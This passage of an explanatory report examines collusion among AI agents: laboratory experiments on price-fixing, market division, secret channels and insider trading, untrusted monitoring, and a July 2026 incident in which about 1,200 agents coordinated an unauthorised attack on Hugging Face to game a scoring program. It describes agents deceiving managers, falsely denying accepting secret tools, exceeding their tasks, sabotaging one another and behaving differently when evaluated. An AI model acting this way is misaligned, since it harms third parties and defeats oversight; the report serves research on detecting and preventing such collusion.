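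Copies matched more often than people even without an incentive, but they also adjusted to the incentives, so their agreement was not just habit. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on how often the two matched. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds the same weakness in games where players do best by acting differently. Two copies that know they are alike have no way to decide which should go first.

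Copies can therefore collude without contact more easily when the plan requires them all to do the same thing than when it requires them to divide up roles. If the principal has already assigned roles, such as contractor and inspector, that can remove the need to divide them up. But a shared preference doesn't help copies collude against a principal who knows about it, and anyone with access to the model can run it to see which option it favours.

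### Shared mistakes

Copies can also fail together when each is trying to do its job. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a gap in what they have learned about old wiring blinds all three to 5% of faults, and that each independently misses 10% of the rest. The share that gets past all three is

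0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%.

Each checker now misses 14.5% of faults instead of only 10%, but together they miss about 50 times as many as before. Adding more checkers with the same gap cannot bring the share of faults they all miss below 5%.

Checkers that miss the same faults because they share a gap in knowledge have not coordinated. They would report the faults if they could see them, and if the gap is old wiring, a manual on it might solve the problem. Checkers that coordinate recognise a fault and pass it anyway. A larger reward for finding faults might lead them to report it, but it won't help a checker that doesn't know what to look for. A shared gap also affects checks of a stranger's work as much as checks of a copy's, whereas coordinating checkers may treat the two differently.

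Models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

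*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models with shared characteristics have more errors in common, and so do more accurate models. Replacing a copy with a different model should therefore help, but a client can't assume that the two will make independent mistakes. Using the same model as both contractor and inspector is particularly risky, because the weakness that caused the contractor's mistake may also stop the inspector from noticing it.

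### Untrusted monitoring

In untrusted monitoring, an untrusted model checks another model's work. The monitor is often a copy of the model it checks, and it might collude with that model.

Redwood Research argues that a monitor probably won't collude, even with a copy of itself, if it wants reward only for its own episode. It gains nothing from the other copy's success, and it risks a low score if it hides misconduct that the developer later finds. The same incentive makes the checker in the colouring protocol expose the solver. This incentive works only while the developer can recognise misconduct after someone points it out, because otherwise the monitor can't expect a reward for an accurate report.

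Other self-directed goals are less reassuring. A model whose main goal is to stay in use might avoid exposing a copy of itself because it expects the developer to withdraw both. If a monitor and the copy it is checking are working toward the same outcome, a reward for the monitor's own run gives it no reason to report the copy. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score.

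Isolating the two copies stops them from sharing what they find during the task, but they may still coordinate. Isolated provers can agree on a plan beforehand, and copies may have acquired something equivalent to a plan in training. Each copy can also work out what the other is likely to do by considering what it would do in the other's place.

Tests help the developer somewhat, because copies have the same dispositions and a finding about one applies to all of them in similar situations, which isn't true of human inspectors. But Duclaux and colleagues point out that seeing only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs reveals nothing about how it behaves on others. Testing can deter misconduct only if the program can't tell real situations from tests. A monitor may report every fault in a test because it is disposed to find faults, because it is disposed to score well, or because it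 has recognised the test, and its reports would look the same in all three cases.

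## Do language-model agents collude in experiments?

In most experiments on collusion, researchers prompt language models with a goal, let them interact, and compare the outcome with some standard of good behaviour. The experiments differ in how strongly they encourage collusion. Some researchers tell agents to form a coalition, others offer a secret advantage that agents can turn down, and others provide only a goal and a way to talk. Collusion in the last kind of experiment should worry a principal most, because it could happen in an ordinary deployment where nobody intended it.

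### Setting prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer started much of this work in 2024 by having language models set prices for competing firms. The models soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Small changes to the prompt's wording affected how much more they charged.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar game with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price of 10. In the standard version, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about 10. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

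The agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list, without communicating directly. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish it, because competitors selling the same product should also end up at the same price. How far above 10 the price settled matters more, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Each agent had to maximise its profit and could send messages, but the prompt didn't suggest what to write. Sellers used the messages to agree on minimum prices and take turns at winning. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game out of 10 for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. When sellers could no longer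 message each other, some made private deals with buyers instead. The same games are listed under models from different companies, which suggests that rival companies' models were forming cartels together.

Nobody told these agents to collude, but the prompt nudged them slightly toward it. It described each agent as purely an "execution algorithm" and put risk checks outside its job, which may have discouraged it from asking whether a deal was legal. The scores also come from a single model's reading of the logs, and they don't measure how much the deals raised prices compared with an auction without messages.

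### Dividing a market

Firms can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin and colleagues (2024) studied two firms that each make two products. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival has the opposite costs. The firms choose quantities, and each product's price is 100 minus half its total quantity.

If each firm does the best it can given the other's output, it makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. The price is then 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable output is 60 units, which raises the price to 70 and its earnings to 1,800. Lin and colleagues' agents, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, couldn't talk to each other but could see past quantities and prices. They specialised almost completely in all ten reported runs with these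 costs.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the game with newer models and tried two ways of preventing collusion: a written ban in each agent's prompt, and a program that monitored the market for signs of collusion and issued warnings, fines and occasional suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated offences.

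They rated each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than in the competitive outcome. Half of the 90 runs without rules reached the top rating. The ban reduced this share only to 44%, while the sanctions reduced it to 5.6%. The ban seemed to backfire with GPT-5 Mini, whose average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

Three of the six pairings used two copies of one model, and three used different models. Averaging the published results for each kind of pairing gives:

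| Pairing | No rules | Written ban | Warnings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Two different models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Pairs of copies of the same model didn't collude more than pairs of different models. One likely reason is that firms in this game don't need to predict each other, because each can see what the other made last round and respond if the other entered the wrong market. A buyer probably couldn't prevent this kind of collusion by choosing suppliers that use different models.

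However, the ratings measure how firms divide the market rather than what buyers pay. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both products are split that way, the run gets the top rating for collusion even though the price, 57.50, is below the competitive price. The program also based its fines partly on the same measures that determined the ratings, so agents had a direct reason to improve their ratings. The fines clearly changed what the agents did, but the ratings don't show how prices changed.

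### A private channel between teammates

Firms in a market have a reason to collude, but teammates working on a common task shouldn't need secrecy. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether teammates would collude anyway if they could talk privately. In one task, agents acting for software engineers with different skills discuss which jobs need doing, and then each picks one. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one, and described the private channel neutrally. They ran the tasks on 19 models, with and without the private channel, and compared the results.

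Their measure of collusive action is based on regret, which is how much more reward an agent could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else's stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair. For example, if each member of the pair could have earned 1 more by picking a different job, and each of the others could have earned 3 more, the pair's advantage is 2, meaning its members got closer than the others to their best available jobs. An AI judge separately scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

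Adding the channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the interval for that estimate is −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce. Nakamura and colleagues then ran more trials with GPT-4.1 mini and found an average increase of 2.18, with an interval that only just excludes zero. They had picked this model because its first result was large, so the finding is weak evidence about models in general.

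The increase in collusive talk may not be very worrying either. On the judge's simplest scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message from this experiment, an agent claims a job that suits it, suggests a cheaper one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, all of which a good teammate would say in public. The private channel also gave the pair more chances to talk, so the increase could come from secrecy, extra conversation or both.

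When the experimenters told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the judge's score rose by at least 1 point for 15 of the 19 models, and the pair's advantage also increased for 15. Even so, agents often made plans that they failed to carry out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Two agents running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they could choose first, because they passed over better jobs that were still available.

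In a hospital task, coalitions did much better when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. Coalitions of ordinary departments often had too few options to achieve their aims. A principal with limited time to check agents should therefore start with those whose jobs give them the most influence, and look at what they do as well as what they write.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

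Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents a way to collude and let them refuse it. They used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples but must also keep a river clean for more apples to grow. An agent could accept either a secret channel or secret strategic hints, then choose a partner, who also had to agree.

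The standard offer openly described the advantage as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted at least 98% of the time. Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then tried five other ways of wording the offer. Four of the models show how much the wording mattered for the secret channel:

| Wording of the offer | Mistral-7B | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
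|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly secret and unfair | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Neutral: private and exclusive | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| No mention of the game's designer | 100% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Not labelled unfair | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Raises ethical concerns | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raises ethical concerns and possible penalties | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both models that refused the standard offer accepted the neutral one at least some of the time. The standard wording calls the tool unfair, which someone who wanted agents to collude would be unlikely to do, so a refusal under that wording gives a principal little protection. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the right answer throughout, but this is debatable for the neutral offer, because an agent might reasonably think that a private channel offered as part of a game is within the rules. Still, the two models weren't simply accepting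 everything, since with neutral wording they accepted the secret tools 49% to 100% of the time and ordinary analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time.

Agents used the advantage once they had it. In Zeng and Rudzicz's games of Liar's Bar, agents with a secret channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% in games without one, and scored about 32 points a game instead of 10. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The results for strategic hints are weaker evidence, because the hints told agents not to challenge their partners. Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games only with four small models, and allies often ran on different models.

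Mixing models sometimes prevented alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of strategic hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. One reliable refuser can therefore protect a group, but only if the others keep asking it. In a group of copies of one model, either every member provides this protection or none does.

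Zeng and Rudzicz also asked four newer models whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 reports about secret tools, the models falsely denied accepting one, almost always when the observer couldn't check the record. Claude Sonnet 5 made many of these denials and Claude Opus 5 made none. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some tools that were available to everyone, so it wasn't only hiding unfair advantages.

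### Passing on a secret tip

Some teams do harm without forming a coalition within the group. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, gave seven open models the job of managing an investment portfolio. The agents received a non-public tip about a merger, so trading on it would have been improper. Nobody told them to use the tip or hide it. In some runs, one agent handled everything. In others, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third decided whether to trade and reported to the manager.

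| Outcome | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when questioned, among those that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Overall, teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents did, almost entirely because they traded on the tip more often. After an improper trade, teams and single agents were about equally likely to hide the reason.

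Dividing the work may have made the improper trade seem more acceptable. The first agent's job was to pass on public and private information, so the decision-maker received the tip in a colleague's report, often with a recommendation to act on it. Onyame and colleagues call the result collusion, and the agents did sometimes share a cover story. But a team could make the same trade without any agreement if each member did its own part and left the ethical question to somebody else.

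Onyame and colleagues also trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. This reduced improper trades by teams from 68% to 37%. A further stage of training, in which larger models learned from smaller honest ones, cut the share of team runs with persistent deception from an original 62% to 15%.

### Failure without a deal

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure directly in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked a single agent, or a team of nine copies of the same model, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it couldn't do both. The test had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge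 $500, so even if it treated only 27 patients, the average would be $1,445.

The builders therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two Opus models but only 1 to 5 points with two others. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A team's performance on a task is therefore hard to predict from a single agent's performance or from the team's performance on a different task.

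The team's manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else to solve. They had an AI model read the logs and record whether anyone tested the whole program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Across all the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't control which teams tested their programs. On the news task, the same behaviours clearly explained part of the gap for only one model.

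Neither having programmers review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to state the safety goal in writing and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents.

These teams would be easy to mistake for colluding ones, since nine agents saw or could have seen a danger and nobody reported it. But the two problems call for different remedies. Isolating agents makes collusion harder, but it also makes anyone less likely to see the whole program. A safety lead gives a well-meaning team someone to take charge, but in a colluding team, the lead would be the coalition's most useful member. A principal could put the lead outside the team or use a different model for the role, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested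 only teams of one model.

### Copies that act alike and copies that fight

Anthropic's experiments show that copies of a model can behave very similarly when they have similar instructions. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another, agents sharing a computer system all sent constant requests to get their jobs accepted. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

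Making similar choices doesn't always help copies cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to one another and all settled on the same strategy, but then they defected at the same time and lost most of the benefit of cooperating. An agent that treated its choice as evidence of what its copies would do should have expected them to defect when it did. Either these agents didn't reason that way or the reasoning didn't affect what they did.

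Copies of a model with different instructions can become opponents. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at first, but they soon assumed the others were deliberately getting in their way. They began to lock one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and disguise their own. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour conflicts for each model. Most conflicts between copies of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, while 98% of those between copies of Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

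This is good evidence against treating every group of copies as a team, because each agent worked for the goal in its own prompt. However, some Mythos 5 agents made a truce by agreeing to hold a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. If three separate clients had hired them, two would have found that their agents had agreed to abandon the job. Agents in other runs stopped and asked a person to settle the conflict, which is what most clients would want.

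### Do the agents have objectives of their own?

A model that fixes prices after being told to maximise profit may not pursue profit in its next conversation. This makes little difference to a company that uses such models to set prices, because its prompt will probably include the same instruction. It matters more for the disagreement between Drexler and Yudkowsky, which is about systems that might pursue aims nobody gave them. An experiment that prompts an agent to play a conspirator can show whether the agent is able to conspire, but not whether it would do so without being told to.

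Some choices depended on the assigned goal. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of secret hints fell from 100% to 14%. But it still accepted the secret channel every time, and none of the eight open models changed its answers. The experiment can't tell us whether those models valued winning for its own sake or inferred from the scoring rules that they were supposed to win.

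Models may also behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 always accepted the neutral offer of a secret channel when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, but always refused when one was mentioned, even if the prompt added that the evaluator couldn't see its decision.

This instability is a problem for the contracts and rewards described earlier, all of which assume that an agent's payoffs stay fixed. A client can work out what bonus will outweigh a bribe only if the agent values the bonus and the bribe consistently. If rewording the offer can reverse the agent's choice, a bonus that works in one conversation may fail in the next.

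A better test would keep the payoffs the same while changing the wording, the assigned role and the partner. If agents repeatedly gave up reward for the same unassigned goal, that would be evidence that they had an objective of their own. If they did so only with their own copies, a principal would have reason to treat those copies as a team. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made the most direct comparison between copies and mixed pairs, but their firms could coordinate by watching the market. Copies should have a larger advantage when they can't observe each other, as when an isolated monitor checks its own copy's work, but none of these experiments tested that case.

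## What did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about coordination between copies?

Researchers set up the groups in those experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group that nobody had set up, although OpenAI meant each to work alone. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running at once on ExploitGym, a test of 898 cybersecurity tasks. For each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Many tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not lead to the flag.

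OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

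Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags. They carried on because they thought the scoring program would also check whether they had used the intended weakness, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so they could have passed straight away. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did not improve their scores.

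### Agents who gave up their own runs

Agents who each maximise their own score would share a discovery only if they expected something in return. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, but these were a tiny part of the traffic. Most agents gave away information with no clear benefit to their own task. They preferred work that would also help them, but the investigators didn't notice any agents leaving generally useful work to others.

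Some agents went further and ran experiments likely to ruin their own runs, so that the others could learn from the results. One agent tried something another had suggested, and its record ends right afterwards. Some of these volunteers therefore seem to have been worse off, contrary to Rose and colleagues' view that no agent was.

When an agent ends its run to help others, how much we can infer about its objective depends on what it thought it was giving up. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing if it carries on, but ending its run would make each of 300 others 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass. An agent that cares only about its own score would carry on, while one that cares about the group's total would stop, because the group would gain 0.3 passes on average and lose 0.05. But if the agent has no chance of passing, it loses nothing by stopping, so even a slight wish to help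 is enough to make it stop.

Many of the volunteers were close to that last case. They had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and believed the scoring program would disqualify them for it. Others had little budget left. One agent had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it, but agreed after others urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Wijk and colleagues could not find out how that agent's experiment ended.

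Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent seems to have given in. Members of a team in the strict sense should need less persuading, though they might disagree about what is best for the group.

The agent that first proposed one series of experiments backed out of running its own. It put the risk of failing its task at perhaps more than 20% and saw little left to learn. These agents seem to have cared about each other's scores as well as their own, though not equally, and they helped most readily when helping required little sacrifice.

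### Managers and conflicts

Unlike a single mind, the agents needed managers. The most active manager arrived about ten hours after the first message. It had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget, and it took over that agent's notes. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents that were near the end of their budgets and talk them into risky experiments.

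The agents developed rules for sharing work that let an agent own a job, put a hold on it or veto another agent's plan. Sometimes the rules worked well. When the owner of one file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then did the owner's job, and the owner later thanked it. But another agent gave the group only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. Others overwrote work that was on hold, and the main manager complained of "too many duplicate efforts". OpenAI quotes an agent whose work was stuck behind another agent's programs and whose requests for a pause got no response.

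In theory, a team whose members can communicate freely does as well as a single player. These agents could post whatever they liked but still fell well short of that. The theory assumes that everyone receives every message in time and can work out the best joint plan. Here, agents had to divide their attention among thousands of messages and could not be sure who had written them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing keys so that others could verify their signatures.

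Being copies probably helped the agents in other ways. They often immediately understood very terse messages from unfamiliar agents, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because they shared a model and worked on similar tasks. Two agents also invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without one copying the other. This fits the laboratory finding that copies easily settle on the same idea but have trouble dividing up roles. The managers' assignments partly solved that problem.

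Despite the disorder, the group reached goals that one agent probably would not have reached alone, even with much more time. In some experiments, one agent had to end its run while others waited for the result, which a lone agent could not do.

### What the agents wanted

A coordinated adversary would have set out to harm OpenAI or Hugging Face. The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and list every motive they found:

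| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or systems that the group could use | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help peers or return a favour | 21 |

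The agents wanted to pass a test. Harming either company was not among their listed goals, but most of them were willing to accept the damage as a side effect. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. They worked hard to deceive the scoring program but rarely wrote about deceiving people.

Some agents also kept to limits that an adversary would have ignored. One asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. OpenAI also found agents that read the board, judged the attack unethical and left.

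None of them told a human, however. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Drexler's proposal relies on at least one agent exposing a plot, and here even the agents that refused to take part didn't report it. But nobody had asked them to report misconduct or offered them anything in return, so the case is a poor test of rewards for informing.

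### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the sharing is that the agents had a common objective. A general way to fool the scoring program would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent's pass took nothing away from another's. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Even if each agent's goal was only for its own run to pass, most of them needed the same discovery. Independent parties in that position might also have pooled their work. A common objective explains most of the sharing, but it doesn't explain why an agent gave up a real chance of passing.

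The research model's training may explain more. OpenAI trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, including by delegating parts of a task. In a later review, OpenAI found rare cases during training in which agents had improvised their own communication channels without permission. Training then reinforced the behavior, and the more serious cases became more common. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of approved teamwork, where working with other agents is useful.

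Training of this kind would also explain why agents took orders from strangers. One agent was reluctant to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the behaviour is less worrying if it comes largely from training models as subagents, working under another agent's direction, than if models learn it as a generally useful strategy.

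A third possibility is that the agents tended to help their peers. Several wrote that an experiment would benefit only others, then ran it anyway. One built a tool for another agent partly out of intellectual interest. This may not be a separate explanation, since the same training could have produced the tendency. It is also unclear whether the agents helped each other because they were copies. When they called each other "exact duplicates", they meant that they had the same task. The cooperation also included agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board. But both models came from OpenAI, and the investigators do not report how often agents of each kind found the board and ignored it.

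Ideas and goals also spread from agent to agent. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off joined it. That rate may not apply to all of the tens of thousands of copies that were running because, as Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may have encouraged agents that were already inclined to cheat rather than corrupting well-behaved ones.

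Anderson also warns that copies can go wrong together without exchanging messages, if something in a shared environment affects them all in the same way. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of misbehaving in a given week. If they misbehave independently, about one does so each week, and a principal who can deal with a few at a time will usually cope. If a single trigger affects them all, all 100 misbehave together in about one week out of 100, and none do in the other weeks. The average is the same, but the principal needs to be able to deal with all 100 at once.

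This kind of failure doesn't require a secret goal that the model pursues everywhere. Anderson therefore thinks evidence against such a goal is not enough to show that a large group of copies is safe, and recommends having a different model monitor the agents, preferably one from a different family.

### What the investigators could not test

The four explanations lead to different predictions. If a common objective was the main cause, cooperation should collapse when one agent's pass reduces another's chances. If training was the main cause, a similar model without training in teamwork should cooperate much less. If copies favour each other, they should be less willing to make sacrifices for a different model. Testing these predictions would have required running the research model again, but OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. The investigation also did not cover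 how the behaviour arose in training.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made that agent's motives look better or the group look more organised. The investigators could not rule out that the agents lied to them. They also had no time to check the list of motives carefully, so its exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

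Most of the attackers, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, probably because of something outside their control. They never got as far as submitting an answer, so nobody knows how many would have kept helping the group if that had meant passing up a good chance of their own.

### Mythos 5 at the AI Security Institute

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported a smaller case in August 2026. It had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Mythos 5, did so in nine of its 43 runs. According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across runs, and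 some used accounts that other agents had created.

Anderson considers this case less serious than the OpenAI one, but it shows that unsanctioned coordination is not limited to one company's models. Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents too, so the case doesn't help much in deciding between training and the other explanations.

In a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied how the model justified its attacks. In simulated repeats of the test, it often decided for invalid reasons that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Many agents could therefore use the same bad excuse without having to persuade each other, and using a mix of models might not prevent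 this.

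## Can collusion be detected?

The investigators of the July attack could read the agents' messages and reasoning, but a client often has only the finished work and the checkers' verdicts. Honest checkers agree with each other, as colluding ones do. For example, two honest inspectors who examine the same sound house should both pass it. Economists call this an identification problem, because honesty and collusion produce the same observation and the client can't tell from it which one occurred.

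Suppose 95% of houses are soundly wired. An honest inspector passes every sound house and misses 10% of faulty ones, independently of the other inspector. Two honest inspectors then both pass a house with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.9505.

Two inspectors with a deal pass everything. If the client thinks 5% of pairs have a deal, then after two passes the probability of a deal is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9505) ≈ 5.2%.

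The two passes raise the client's suspicion from 5% to 5.2%. After 20 houses in a row with two passes each, it reaches about 13%, but only if the client is sure that 5% of this contractor's houses are faulty. Otherwise, the perfect record might just mean that the contractor is good.

If the client knows that a house is faulty, two passes are much stronger evidence of a deal. Honest inspectors would both miss the fault only 1% of the time, so the probability of a deal rises from 5% to 84%. It rises only to 47% if the inspectors share a blind spot that hides 5% of faults, as copies of a model might.

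### Comparing agents with independent competitors

Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, because honest competitors all raise their prices too when costs rise across an industry. Chassang and Ortner (2022) explain in *Regulating Collusion* that since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), American courts have required evidence of a plausible agreement, not just parallel conduct, before they will hear a case.

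Statistical screens check for conduct that independent firms would not choose. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) applies one such screen, a test by Bajari and Ye, to suspected cartels. The test checks for two properties that competing firms' bids should have after allowing for differences in their costs. The bids should be independent, so that one firm's bid doesn't help predict another's, and exchangeable, so that two firms would swap bids if they swapped costs.

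Other screens use close contests. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe Japanese auctions in which firms bid again if every bid is above a secret limit. If the two lowest bids were almost tied and the firms were competing, those two firms should be about equally likely to bid lowest the second time. But the original lowest bidder stayed lowest more than 95% of the time. The second and third bidders changed places about half the time, so they may have bid only to make the auction look competitive.

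Researchers tried a test for collusion on Ohio school milk contracts, where a cartel was known to have operated. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati had agreed that each school district's existing supplier would win again. Existing suppliers often win honest auctions too, because their costs are lower, but that advantage shouldn't make them more common among narrow winners than among narrow losers. Outside Cincinnati, they made up about the same share of both groups. Around Cincinnati, they were roughly 80% of narrow winners and 20% of narrow losers.

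Chassang and Ortner recommend "safe" tests, which competitive firms are almost certain to pass whatever their costs and information. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) show that screening with safe tests doesn't harm competitive industries or create new ways to collude, even if cartels adapt to it. The tradeoff is that a cartel also passes if competition could explain its bids.

If firms fail a safe test, at least one of them wasn't making the most profitable choice given what the others did. This doesn't prove that they had an agreement, since a firm might have misjudged its rivals or made a mistake. The tests also rely on the assumption that firms want profit, and a client may not know what an AI agent wants. Nakamura and colleagues' regret measure makes a similar comparison for AI agents, but it works only on tasks that put a value on every choice. For inspectors, the equivalent of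 Bajari and Ye's test is to check that one inspector's verdict doesn't help predict the other's once the client knows the state of the wiring. Honest copies of one model could fail this test because they miss the same faults.

### Planting cases with known answers

A client who plants faults doesn't have to guess how often work is faulty. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, did this with boards of AI reviewers. They wrote 36 proposed code changes, each with a known flaw such as a missing access check, and secretly told some reviewers to get the change approved. Honest boards sometimes approved flawed code too, so a detector that used only the votes caught just 15% of collusion when limited to false alarms on 1% of honest episodes.

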